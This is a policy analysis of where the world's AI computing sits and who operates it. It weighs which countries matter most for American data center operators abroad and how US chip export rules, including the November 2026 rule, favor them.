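AI computing is more concentrated in the United States than data centers in general are. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 large AI systems and found that 75% of their computing performance was in the United States and 15% in China as of March 2025. They estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's total, so one more large system could noticeably change the shares. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures in later data of this kind as lower bounds.

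Customs records offer a check that does not depend on companies announcing their systems. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from an AI research group, uses these records and data on domestic chip production. It estimates that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips made in China. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. The two methods differ too much for the small gap between this 72% and the 75% to indicate an American decline.

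Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI separately estimates may make up about a third of China's computing power.

The big cloud companies normally run the chips they own, so ownership is a fairly good guide to who operates them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company rather than the AI developer that uses them, which also fits the definition of an operator. But the data do not show where the chips are. Subtracting the 72% located in the United States from the 71% that the five companies own does not reveal anything about their foreign operations, because many other companies also own chips in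 the United States.

*人工智能计算主权*, a study by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu of what they call compute sovereignty, is the closest newer match to Richardson and colleagues' question. They ask separately how much AI computing a country hosts, which countries' companies are behind it, and which countries' companies supply the chips. Their census covers nine cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70% of the global market.

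The researchers counted cloud regions, which are clusters of connected data centers that a provider offers to customers as one location. Of 225 regions, 132 had AI accelerators. The United States hosted 26 of these, China 22 and the European Union 27, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. American firms ran 87 of the 132, Chinese firms 39 and European firms 6, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*.

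These two sets of figures allow a rough estimate for the rest of the world. If American firms run all 26 regions in the United States and Chinese firms run all 22 in China, 84 regions remain elsewhere, of which American firms run 61, Chinese firms 17 and European firms 6. The American share is about 73%, close to the 75% that Richardson and colleagues found for investment value with a known operator. The Chinese share is about 20%, far above the 1% of investment value outside China attributed to Chinese firms. This gap may arise because Chinese firms run many small regions abroad, or because the investment data miss much of their spending.

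The census deliberately leaves out smaller local providers. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that these companies may contribute meaningfully in their home markets, so 73% is probably too high for all cloud computing. The method also can't measure size, because it records which types of chip a region offers but not how many, as the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains.

### Whether the American share has changed since 2024

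According to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025), the share of hyperscale capacity located in the United States rose from 54% at the end of 2024 to 55% in the third quarter of 2025, and had been 52% three years before that. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) reports that Tokyo and Sydney have since dropped out of the 20 largest hyperscale markets, and that five of those markets are now outside the United States, down from seven two years earlier.

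Epoch AI estimates that the five big American companies owned 63% of the world's AI computing in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, while the combined share of all hyperscale capacity held by Amazon, Microsoft and Google fell slightly, from 59% at the end of 2024 to 57% in August 2026. Other American companies probably gained some of that lost share, since Synergy now also names Oracle and CoreWeave among the leading firms.

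None of these figures shows whether American firms' share of computing *outside* the United States has grown or shrunk. They could be gaining overall because they are building so much at home, while losing contracts abroad to national companies. Richardson and colleagues' dataset can't be used to answer this because it ends in 2024, and spending has since risen sharply. Hyperscale companies spent $142 billion worldwide in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, they would match the dataset's $360 billion total in less than eight months.

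### What policymakers can use

American firms probably operate at least half of the large data center projects outside the United States and China, measured by value. The census of cloud regions suggests that their share is higher for AI services that anyone can rent. American firms therefore already hold most of the positions that Washington might want to keep, so losing existing contracts is as serious a concern as failing to win new ones.

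The computing at stake is the part that American firms operate abroad, which makes up only 22 of the 76 percentage points of world computing in the original calculation. For AI, the share is probably smaller. If 18% of AI computing is outside the United States and China, and American firms operate 56% of that, their share abroad is about 10% of the world total. If they also operate all the computing there that has no known operator, the figure is about 15%.

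Even one percent of the world's AI computing is a lot. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns the equivalent of 5 million Nvidia H100 accelerators, about a quarter of the world total. One percent of the total is therefore about 200,000 H100s, roughly the size of xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI system that Pilz and colleagues knew of in March 2025. A handover that moved one percentage point of the total could put a site that size under a different operator.

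The worldwide figures are a poor basis for decisions about particular countries, whose priority depends on more than their size. In India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion in projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Local firms may run these projects, or the press may just never have mentioned who does. Across the dataset, projects without a known operator represent about $130 billion. Finding out who runs the largest of them would narrow the estimate considerably and show which contracts American firms could still compete for.

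## Deciding which locations matter most

Ranking countries makes sense only for computing that should be abroad. An American operator gives the U.S. government some legal reach over a data center near Lisbon, but U.S. law would fully cover the same machines in Virginia. A subsidy for American operators that drew a project out of the United States would therefore reduce the government's authority over it. The policy is useful mainly for computing that will be abroad anyway or that the United States has no room for.

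### Whether computing should be abroad

The case for keeping data centers in the United States is strongest for training frontier models, the most advanced AI models of their time. Training produces a set of numbers called the model's weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training. In late 2024, as American companies signed several deals in the Middle East, the news site Transformer asked researchers about the risks. Yusuf Mahmood of the research institute RAND expected weights to be significantly harder to protect abroad. Konstantin Pilz, who studies the chip industry, thought China would find models much easier to steal there, partly because American intelligence agencies can do less to prevent or investigate thefts in other countries. Pilz added that China might not need to steal models if the host country rented it computing power or trained models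 on its behalf.

Hosting American AI infrastructure could also give a government leverage in a diplomatic dispute, because moving the work elsewhere would be slow and expensive, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the first paper from a project funded by Google's charitable arm. The paper compares this with the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it does not expect data centers to become as concentrated. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that members of Congress have repeated intelligence agencies' warnings about ties between the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and China.

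The case for building abroad starts with electricity. A forecast cited by Transformer exaggerates the U.S. shortage by comparing worldwide demand with American supply: AI data centers around the world would need another 130 gigawatts by 2030, while total American generation would grow by only 30. Still, Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, reports that data centers in Virginia were waiting four to seven years for a grid connection. Public resistance has grown since then. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), from the Arab Gulf States Institute, cites a survey in which the share of Americans who oppose new data centers in their own community rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Some counties have stopped approving them.

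Foreign sites are not always faster, however. An economic model by the Just Security article's authors suggests that connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE before the 2026 war with Iran, compared with two years in the United States. They assume the war adds six months, which would bring the UAE to 28 months. American developers can also build power plants beside their data centers instead of waiting for the grid, and Brookings finds that they do so faster than developers in most other large economies. A shortage of power at home may justify some building abroad, but it doesn't justify building in every country that offers cheap electricity.

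Another argument concerns foreign markets. Running a trained model to answer users' requests (inference) works better near the users because the answers arrive sooner. Somebody will therefore build data centers for this work in Brazil or Indonesia, and Egan argues that Chinese companies will do it if American ones don't. Egan's precedent is Huawei, which sold mobile network equipment around the world before the United States and its allies had settled on a response. Removing that equipment has been expensive. Congress authorized another $3 billion for rural American networks in late 2024, and the British company BT put its cost at about $646 million. Data centers may be just as hard to replace. But China had few advanced chips to spare for export when Egan wrote, so the urgency depends on how soon that changes.

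A January 2026 memo from the Middle East Institute argues more broadly that the United States must build more total computing than China and should use the Gulf to serve customers in Asia and Africa. Computing in the Gulf adds to American strength only to the extent that Americans can use it and Washington can influence its use, so the memo's argument depends partly on who operates the sites.

*The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026) proposes global partnerships and urges companies and politicians to rebuild trust in AI at home. Egan's compromise would keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, and let American companies supply smaller amounts of computing elsewhere. This is sensible, but it protects model weights less than it seems to. A company that runs its best model in a foreign data center must put the weights there,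 even if it trained the model in Texas. The compromise would keep the newest weights safe only if companies also served foreign customers from home for a while, or sent older models abroad.

### What makes a location strategic

Egan names six priority countries for American partnerships. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have the energy and money to rival American computing, India and Brazil are emerging economies that China might draw closer, and Australia and the United Kingdom are allies that the United States could trust with frontier training. Egan's purpose is broader than deciding where American operators matter. Australia, for example, already hosts the secret American-Australian facility at Pine Gap and might be an excellent place for a secure training site. But its government would probably cooperate with Washington whoever ran the site, so an American operator would add little.

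Six criteria fit the narrower question better.

*Expected computing capacity* is the amount of computing that will actually run at a site, which can be far less than the owner has announced. An analyst can estimate it by multiplying the announced capacity by the chance that the owner builds it and the chance that it stays in service. Richardson and colleagues traced most setbacks to politics and regulation in the host country or to shortages of money, energy, skilled people or chips.

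*The likely successor* is whoever would run the site if no American firm did. A Chinese successor is the worst case for Washington, because China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese companies to assist the country's intelligence services. A French or Indian successor would probably still use American chips, and its government might help with an investigation.

*Usable legal reach* is what U.S. officials could obtain in practice from an American operator, given the host country's laws. It is lower if the American firm runs only the cooling, if customers hold their own encryption keys, or if a local court could put an administrator in charge. Officials should count only the reach they would lose if another operator replaced the American firm.

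*Diversion risk* is the chance that controlled chips, or the computing they provide, will reach a forbidden user. Egan cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 GPUs into China in 2024. Brookings notes that thieves could carry off an Nvidia H100 far more easily than the very large chips made by Cerebras. Diversion risk can count for or against a location. If the data center will exist anyway, a high risk makes an honest American operator more valuable, because it can check who the customers are. But if the chips would be there only because of American policy, the added risk is a drawback of that policy.

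*Energy and network position* determine how easily another site could replace a location. Spare power, cooling and good cable links to many users make it hard to replace, especially for inference.

*Exposure to attack* reduces the computing a site is likely to deliver over its lifetime, and may depend on who operates it.

### Combining the criteria

The simplest way to combine these is to estimate how much computing a policy would bring within Washington's reach, and then subtract what the policy costs:

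score = V × C × ΔP × L − K

C is the expected capacity in megawatts, after allowing for delays, power shortages and attacks. ΔP is how much the policy changes the probability that the operator is American. L, between 0 and 1, is the usable legal reach that an American operator would add compared with the operator likely to replace it. V is the dollar value that officials place on one megawatt fully within legal reach, and K is the cost of the policy, including any added diversion risk and diplomatic damage.

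The numbers in the table below are illustrative, and the three sites are invented.

| Invented site | Expected capacity (C) | Chance of an American operator without and with the policy | Added legal reach (L) | C × ΔP × L | Cost (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large campus | 1,000 MW | 90%, 95% | 0.4 | 20 MW | $5 million |
| Medium site | 300 MW | 30%, 60% | 0.6 | 54 MW | $30 million |
| Small site | 100 MW | 20%, 80% | 0.8 | 48 MW | $10 million |

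If officials value each megawatt at $1 million, the small site scores $38 million, the medium site $24 million and the large campus $15 million. The campus comes last because an American firm will very probably run it anyway. If officials multiplied capacity by the final chance of an American operator, rather than by the change in that chance, they would get 380 megawatts for the large campus, 108 for the medium site and 64 for the small site, which would reverse the ranking.

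The ranking also depends on the weights. If each megawatt is valued at $5 million, the medium site moves ahead of the small one, $240 million to $230 million, because its higher cost matters less. The two sites tie at about $3.3 million per megawatt. Officials who care more about legal reach could square L, which penalizes weak reach more heavily. At $5 million per megawatt, the small site would then lead again, $182 million to $132 million.

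Small errors in ΔP can also change the ranking. If the chance of an American operator at the large campus without the policy were 84% instead of 90%, the policy would raise it by 11 percentage points instead of 5. The campus would then score $39 million at the original valuation and rank first. Nobody can forecast such a probability to within six points, so officials should try a range of values and distrust any ranking that changes easily. The formula is most useful for ruling sites out. If an American firm is certain to stay without the policy, or if the host would block every order the firm received, the score cannot rise above zero, however large the site is.

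### The Gulf

The Gulf's announced projects are very large. In May 2025 the Trump administration and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to Egan, the UAE would reportedly import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42, the state-backed Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies' data centers in the country. The chief executive of Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund created, wants a 6.6-gigawatt facility by 2034.

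Approvals and deliveries have been much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 chips each. The Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt of data center capacity requires about 500,000 chips, so each approval was enough for roughly 70 megawatts. Just Security reports that G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size by July 2026.

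War has since reduced the region's expected capacity further. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the Middle East, in response to an American military operation against Iran. AWS reported structural damage, power cuts, and water damage from fire suppression systems. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain again. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had used cruise missiles against Amazon's central data infrastructure there. The claim that the strike destroyed the hub comes from Iran.

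In September AWS told customers that it could not restore data and resources held only in its Bahrain region or only in one damaged UAE zone, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). A cloud region normally contains several availability zones, which are groups of data centers far enough apart that one accident should not disable them all. AWS said the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what its services could withstand. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reports that customers had to move their work to other regions. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* adds that Amazon gave no date for recovery and that the UAE was considering underground data centers.

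Having an American operator may have made these sites more attractive targets. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guard chose the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence work. If that was the real motive, putting an American firm in charge of a site within Iran's range lowers the capacity the site can be expected to deliver. The Revolutionary Guard has also threatened Stargate UAE, the country's best-known data center campus. Reinforced buildings and air defenses would help, but Brookings doubts that they can reliably stop repeated attacks by cheap drones or protect the off-site power supply. In Just Security's model, even modest assumptions about wartime delays and costs make a data center in the UAE less profitable than one in the United States.

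The UAE and Saudi Arabia also differ in what an American operator would add. American companies already expect to run most of the UAE's new computing, so a policy could change less there. The uncertain part is G42's share. In July 2026 the United States put the UAE in the same export category as its close allies, so G42 can buy chips directly and now has less need for an American partner. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised to turn G42 into an American company with mainly American shareholders. American shareholders alone would not normally give it U.S. nationality. If G42 moved its incorporation and headquarters to the United States, Washington could gain an American operator without having to replace G42.

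Saudi Arabia is more contested. Richardson and colleagues found both American-run and Chinese-run projects there, and Huawei is the main supplier of its 5G networks. It is therefore more plausible that a Chinese firm would replace an American operator there than in the UAE. However, the Emirati company G42 may have broken with China less completely than it seemed. G42 agreed to give up its Chinese investments, but they reportedly went to a fund with the same royal chairman.

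In both monarchies, the usable legal reach could shrink quickly. Egan observes that the Saudi ruler can change a law within weeks if it obstructs the government's plans. Investors like this speed when they need a permit, but the ruler could order a handover to a local company just as quickly.

### Southeast Asia and Brazil

Southeast Asia and Brazil are less exposed to war than the Gulf, and Chinese companies compete in both.

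Egan counts Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent among the firms building data centers and other digital infrastructure in Southeast Asia, so a Chinese firm could well replace an American one that left. Chinese customers also use data centers in third countries to rent computing they cannot buy at home, which makes the operator's records unusually valuable. But the expected capacity is uncertain. Malaysia had one of the highest setback rates in the data from Richardson and colleagues, though the data cover announcements only up to 2024 and newer sites may have done better. Legal systems also differ across the region, so an estimate of legal reach for Malaysia is weak evidence about Indonesia or Vietnam.

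Brazil has more than half of Latin America's data center capacity and gets most of its power from renewable sources. The largest project that Egan describes, Scala AI City, is supposed to reach 4.75 gigawatts with an investment of $50 billion, but its first stage is 54 megawatts, about 1% of the plan. Officials who ranked Brazil by the announced figure would mostly be counting data centers that do not yet exist.

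Scala, the Brazilian company behind the project, provides buildings, power and cooling to foreign cloud companies, which run their own machines. Who rents the halls therefore matters more to Washington than who owns them. Many of Scala's customers are American, and Egan thinks it highly likely that some are Chinese, given Brazil's technology partnerships with China. Replacing Scala with an American property company would do little, but helping an American cloud company lease the next hall could determine who holds the customer accounts.

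Brazil allowed Huawei into its 5G networks despite American pressure, partly because Huawei was much cheaper. Price may decide Brazil's cloud contracts too, so an American incentive could make a real difference. But Brazil's independence also limits Washington's legal reach. President Lula's government wants national sovereignty in AI, has courted investment from both the United States and China, and might resist an American order to cut off a Brazilian customer.

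### Europe

American firms probably run most of the cloud regions with AI chips in the European Union, since Hawkins and colleagues found few run by European companies anywhere in the world. That share could shrink. The Dutch parliament has approved motions for a national cloud under Dutch control, dozens of European technology companies have asked for a rule that favors European suppliers, and the EU hopes to raise the equivalent of $230 billion for AI computing through one of its programs. Investment from outside Europe may also help reduce the American share. MGX, an AI investor from Abu Dhabi, recently increased its commitment to a Paris data center project built around the French AI company Mistral.

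The likely successors in these cases are European companies, which would usually keep American chips. Their governments already help American investigators through treaties and police cooperation. The United States would lose speed and some ability to act alone, but much less than if a Chinese company took over. European customers also have more ways to limit an American operator's reach, such as keeping their own encryption keys, which lowers L before any handover.

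Estimates of Europe's future capacity also need to be lowered. About a quarter of the projects in Ireland, the Netherlands and France had reported setbacks, about twice the average in Richardson and colleagues' dataset, and Dutch projects repeatedly struggled with environmental rules. A large American firm could keep its customers in these countries and still have nowhere to put new machines. Subsidies for American operators would not fix that, because a project that is refused planning permission cannot go ahead, whoever operates it.

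### India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa

For India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, Richardson and colleagues report "over $10 billion" in projects without a known American or Chinese operator. It is unclear whether this is the amount in each location or in all four together, and they did not clarify this in the conference version.

The paper's totals are consistent with either reading. Projects without a known American or Chinese operator account for 47% of $360 billion, or about $169 billion. If each of the four countries had more than $10 billion, together they would hold at least $40 billion, or almost a quarter of that amount. If $10 billion were their combined total, they would hold only about 6%. The first reading seems more likely, because it would be strange to single out four countries with such a small share, but the wording doesn't prove it. Richardson and colleagues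 have published the dataset, so adding up the project values by country would show which reading is correct.

India has probably passed $10 billion by itself since then. The Indian conglomerate Reliance was reportedly planning to spend $20–30 billion on a three-gigawatt AI data center with Nvidia chips, and Microsoft had announced another $3 billion for computing and other AI investments in the country. If an American firm left, its replacement would almost certainly not be Chinese, because India has banned more than 200 Chinese apps and effectively kept Huawei out of its 5G networks. Diversion is still a concern, since Egan reports that smugglers have moved AI chips through India to Russia. India's reported setback rate was 10%, slightly below average, so its plans may need to be discounted less than Malaysia's.

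Taiwan and South Korea are unlikely to let a Chinese company run important data centers. They also have leverage over the United States. Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips for American companies, and South Korea is a major source of the fast memory that AI chips need. The United States also depends on both governments to enforce its chip controls, so pressing them to accept American operators could lose more goodwill than the operators are worth. Taiwan would also be the first place at risk in a war with China.

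South Africa is harder to rank. Like India and Brazil, it belongs to the BRICS group of emerging economies, and the Chinese-run projects that Richardson and colleagues found were concentrated in other African countries, such as Ghana, Zambia and Senegal. It is therefore easier to imagine a Chinese firm replacing an American operator in South Africa than in India. But American firms may already run some of the South African projects whose operator is unknown.

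### A provisional order

No public source gives a value of ΔP for any of these places, so nobody can yet put real numbers into the formula. The table lists the fact that would most improve the estimate for each location.

| Location | Likely successor to an American operator | Largest unknown | Data that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | G42 | Whether American firms will really run four-fifths of the new chips | Chip deliveries by operator, and contracts that name who holds the customer accounts |
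| Saudi Arabia | Humain or a Chinese cloud company | How Humain will divide the work with foreign firms | Humain's operating agreements |
| Southeast Asia | Often a Chinese company | How much new capacity Chinese firms run or rent | Operators and tenants of the largest sites, by megawatt |
| Brazil | A Chinese or Brazilian cloud company | Who rents the halls in the largest projects | Leases by megawatt, with each tenant's ultimate parent |
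| Europe | A European company | How many customers actually leave American clouds | Contract renewals by governments and large companies |
| India | An Indian company | Who will run the cloud service at sites like Reliance's | Operating agreements for the largest projects |
| Taiwan and South Korea | A local company | Whether an American operator would add anything to government cooperation | Results of past American requests for customer records |
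| South Africa | A local or Chinese company | Who runs the projects now | A check of each large project's operator |

On present evidence, Brazil and Southeast Asia probably deserve attention first. Both are growing markets where an American firm could lose to a Chinese one, and neither has lost data centers to missile attacks this year. Saudi Arabia may belong with them if the war ends. The UAE has larger plans than Brazil, but American firms already have most of the promised share, and the sites are within range of Iran. Europe and India matter because of their size, though U.S. interests would suffer less if American firms left. Taiwan and South Korea come last, unless their governments want American operators for reasons of their own.

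This order could change quickly. If the leases at Scala AI City were almost entirely American and long-term, Brazil would drop down the list, because the United States would be paying for something that had already happened. If the leases were short and a Chinese cloud company were bidding for the next data hall, even the first 54 megawatts might be worth more effort than a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi.

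## Favoring American operators in chip export rules

U.S. export rules now favor American companies most openly in Brazil and Southeast Asia, where an American operator would probably add the most. Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The exemption costs the government almost nothing and could be worth a lot to an American cloud company. But because it depends on where a company is headquartered, a company may be able to qualify without operating any data centers.

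### How a license rule gives one company an advantage

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company and an American one each want to install 1,000 of Nvidia's B300 accelerators in the Malaysian state of Johor. Only the Malaysian company's supplier needs a license. If BIS takes six months to decide, the American company collects six months of rent before its competitor collects any. A B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November, according to an index cited in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). If customers rented every chip the whole time, the head start would bring in about $31 million in revenue (1,000 chips × 4,368 hours × $7.19).

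The real advantage in speed is probably smaller, because American buyers have to wait for chips too. Stan cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. A Malaysian company that applied for its license on the day it placed its order might get the license before the chips arrived.

Certainty is probably worth more than speed. A bank will hesitate to finance a building for chips that BIS may refuse, and a customer that needs computing next year will prefer a cloud company that is sure to have it. The size of this advantage depends on how often BIS refuses applications. If it approved every Malaysian application within a few weeks, the American company's only advantage would be less paperwork.

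### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the first worldwide rule of this kind, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, a few days before it left office. The rule would have required a license to export advanced chips to almost any country, with exceptions that depended largely on where the buyer had its headquarters.

For cloud companies, the most important exception was validated end-user status. BIS examines a company in advance, and suppliers can then ship to it without a new license for each order. BIS had run such a program for other goods since 2007 and opened it to data centers in autumn 2024. The Diffusion Rule split the status into two kinds. Companies from the United States and about 18 close allies could apply for universal status, which covered the whole company and let it build in most of the world. Companies from most other countries could apply only for national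 status, which covered one country at a time and capped the computing power they could install there. The cap would have reached the equivalent of about 320,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2027.

A company with universal status had to keep at least 75% of its controlled computing in the United States and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. With a million H100s, it would have had to keep at least 500,000 there and could have put at most 70,000 in Malaysia.

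The requirement to keep half of computing at home addresses an objection to the whole policy, that favoring American operators abroad could draw computing out of the United States. It would probably have had little effect on the largest American companies, since most of their AI computing already seems to be at home. The 7% ceiling was a bigger problem for companies that wanted to concentrate their foreign growth in one cheap location. The cloud company Oracle attacked the plan before BIS published it, arguing that it would hand much of the world market to Chinese competitors.

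After protests from industry and from American partners and allies, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. The government never enforced the rule, so there is no evidence on whether company-wide approval would have changed who runs data centers abroad.

### The UAE quota and the investment proposal

The Trump administration first tried to bargain with individual countries. Under the plan for the UAE reported in May 2025, American companies' data centers would receive 400,000 of the country's 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, and G42 would receive the other 100,000. Separate agreements would cover how the companies divided the work of running the sites.

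A quota like this protects the American share only while the chips need licenses and American companies want to install their full share. The first licenses followed no published ratio. Microsoft said it received approval in September 2025 to send the UAE new chips with the computing power of 60,400 older Nvidia A100s. Two months later, the Emirati company G42 received approval for up to 35,000 chips, with several times the computing power of Microsoft's.

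In early 2026 the Commerce Department worked on a new worldwide rule for chip exports. In March, Reuters described a draft that would have given small orders a light review. For orders of 200,000 chips or more, officials were considering requiring either foreign investment in American AI data centers or security guarantees. The investment condition would have brought money and computing to the United States, but it would not have helped American operators abroad. A foreign company could have helped pay for a data center in Texas and then run its own site at home without any American involvement.

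Commerce withdrew the draft from review by other agencies later that month. In August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described a "cut-down" version of the Diffusion Rule that officials might show to industry as soon as September. That version was probably an early form of the November rule. The list of changes that BIS published with the November rule does not include the investment condition, so officials seem to have dropped it, at least as a general requirement.

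By then the UAE had obtained much better terms. In July 2026 the United States moved it into Country Group A:5, the list of close allies, so approved Emirati and American companies there no longer need individual licenses. G42 no longer has to accept a fifth of a quota to get its chips. American companies may still install most of the UAE's new computing capacity, because they have the customers and the money, but the export rules no longer give them an advantage over G42.

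The episode suggests a general difficulty with favoring American firms in a single country. The host government will usually want the same access for its own leading company, and the U.S. government may agree in order to get something else it wants from that government.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS issued the November rule as an interim final rule, so it already applies, but the public can comment until January 19, 2027. The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, requires the new term. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an advanced AI chip.

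The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a license to send the chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, or to transfer them within any of those countries, because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so the government could extend both the requirement and American operators' advantage fairly quickly.

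The requirement does not cover chips for a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. In return, BIS receives regular reports. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the American companies must file them every month. Morrison Foerster writes that the duty falls on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips. These are often the same company, because a cloud company that ships its own servers is the exporter.

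The exemption applies only to the license for these five countries, not to the older license requirements that the rule restores for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, so an American operator that wants to expand in Riyadh has no published advantage over the Saudi company Humain. BIS could still approve the American operator's application sooner, as it did in the UAE in 2025.

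The license requirement for data centers that provide a lot of computing to Chinese companies applies worldwide, including to American operators. It also covers customers from Macau and other arms-embargoed countries. BIS will decide on applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

Factories that make advanced chips must presume that a design is a controlled AI chip unless they have certain kinds of evidence that it isn't. There are fewer ways to overcome this presumption when the designer comes from a country that needs a license. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* explains that Chinese designers will find it harder to use the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. This restriction indirectly helps American operators, because their advantage depends on a shortage of good alternatives to American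 chips.

**The end of the Diffusion Rule.** BIS formally repealed most of the 2025 rule, including several of its exceptions.

### What the limit on Chinese customers amounts to

The limit is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If a chip can work with numbers of several bit lengths, the highest result counts. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds for four chips.

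| Chip | Calculation | TPP of one chip | Chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 | 15,000 × 4 | 60,000 | 200 |

Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72, so three full racks would exceed the limit. If the 8,000 accelerators at the site near Lisbon were H100s and the Japanese tenant had a Chinese parent, the operator could provide the tenant with fewer than a tenth of them without a license.

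The limit is stricter for newer chips than it looks. The B300's high score comes from calculations with 4-bit numbers, which are most useful for running trained models, while developers do much of their training with longer numbers. In 16-bit calculations, 200 B300s provide about a third less computing power than 758 H100s, though both reach the limit.

In 90 days, 758 H100s could perform at most 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. This is enough to train a useful model but far too little for a new frontier model. A Chinese company could try to get around the limit by renting a little from each of many data centers. BIS therefore counts data centers together if they are "linked", meaning that they share work and data over a network as though they were one site.

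That provision may be harder on American operators than on small local ones. A large cloud company normally connects its data centers so that customers can move work between them. If BIS treated 20 of its sites as linked, they would share a single allowance of 758 H100s for Chinese customers, while 20 unconnected local companies with one site each could together provide 15,160. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Doing so would reduce the legal risk but lose some of the flexibility that makes a large cloud efficient.

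It is also unclear whether BIS will apply the limit to each customer separately or to all covered customers combined. Morrison Foerster describes a limit on what a data center provides to covered "companies", while BIS's introduction refers to computing for "an entity". A site with ten Chinese tenants that each rent 700 H100s would be far over the limit if BIS combines them, but within it if BIS counts each one separately. A cautious operator will combine them until BIS clarifies the point.

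### What it costs an American operator

At late November prices, renting out 200 B300s brings in about $12.6 million a year if they are never idle. Without a license, that is roughly the most an American operator can earn from renting B300s to Chinese companies at one site or linked group of sites.

An operator in Johor that had rented 5,000 B300s to Chinese customers would have to find new customers for 4,800 of them or apply for a license. If those chips stood idle for a year, the operator would lose about $302 million in revenue. If it rented them out again immediately, it would lose only the difference between the old price and the new one. Stan reports that the hourly price per chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, a difference of about $22 million a year on 4,800 chips.

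The smaller loss is more likely for a well-known American company. B300 rents were still 58% higher in late November than a year earlier, so demand remained strong. Ronit Jain, who runs the computing exchange that compiles the index, told Bloomberg that smaller Asia-Pacific cloud companies with Chinese customers had excess capacity and were trying to sell it to American buyers. Big American cloud companies already serve such buyers, but they would be competing with this spare capacity, and Jain expects prices to keep falling.

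American companies can also move their Chinese customers' computing to the United States. The rule controls shipments and transfers of chips abroad, and Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies may still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. An American operator with spare machines in Virginia could keep a Chinese customer that a Malaysian competitor would have to drop. Washington would have fuller legal authority over the work there, but it may not want Chinese companies to use scarce American electricity, and Congress could close this route.

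Operators must also spend money checking whether customers, including those that rent through a reseller, have direct or indirect Chinese owners. They face some risk from past business as well, because BIS made statements about the legality of earlier data center arrangements with Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster calls those statements contestable. An American company that served such customers before November may therefore need lawyers even if it stops serving them now.

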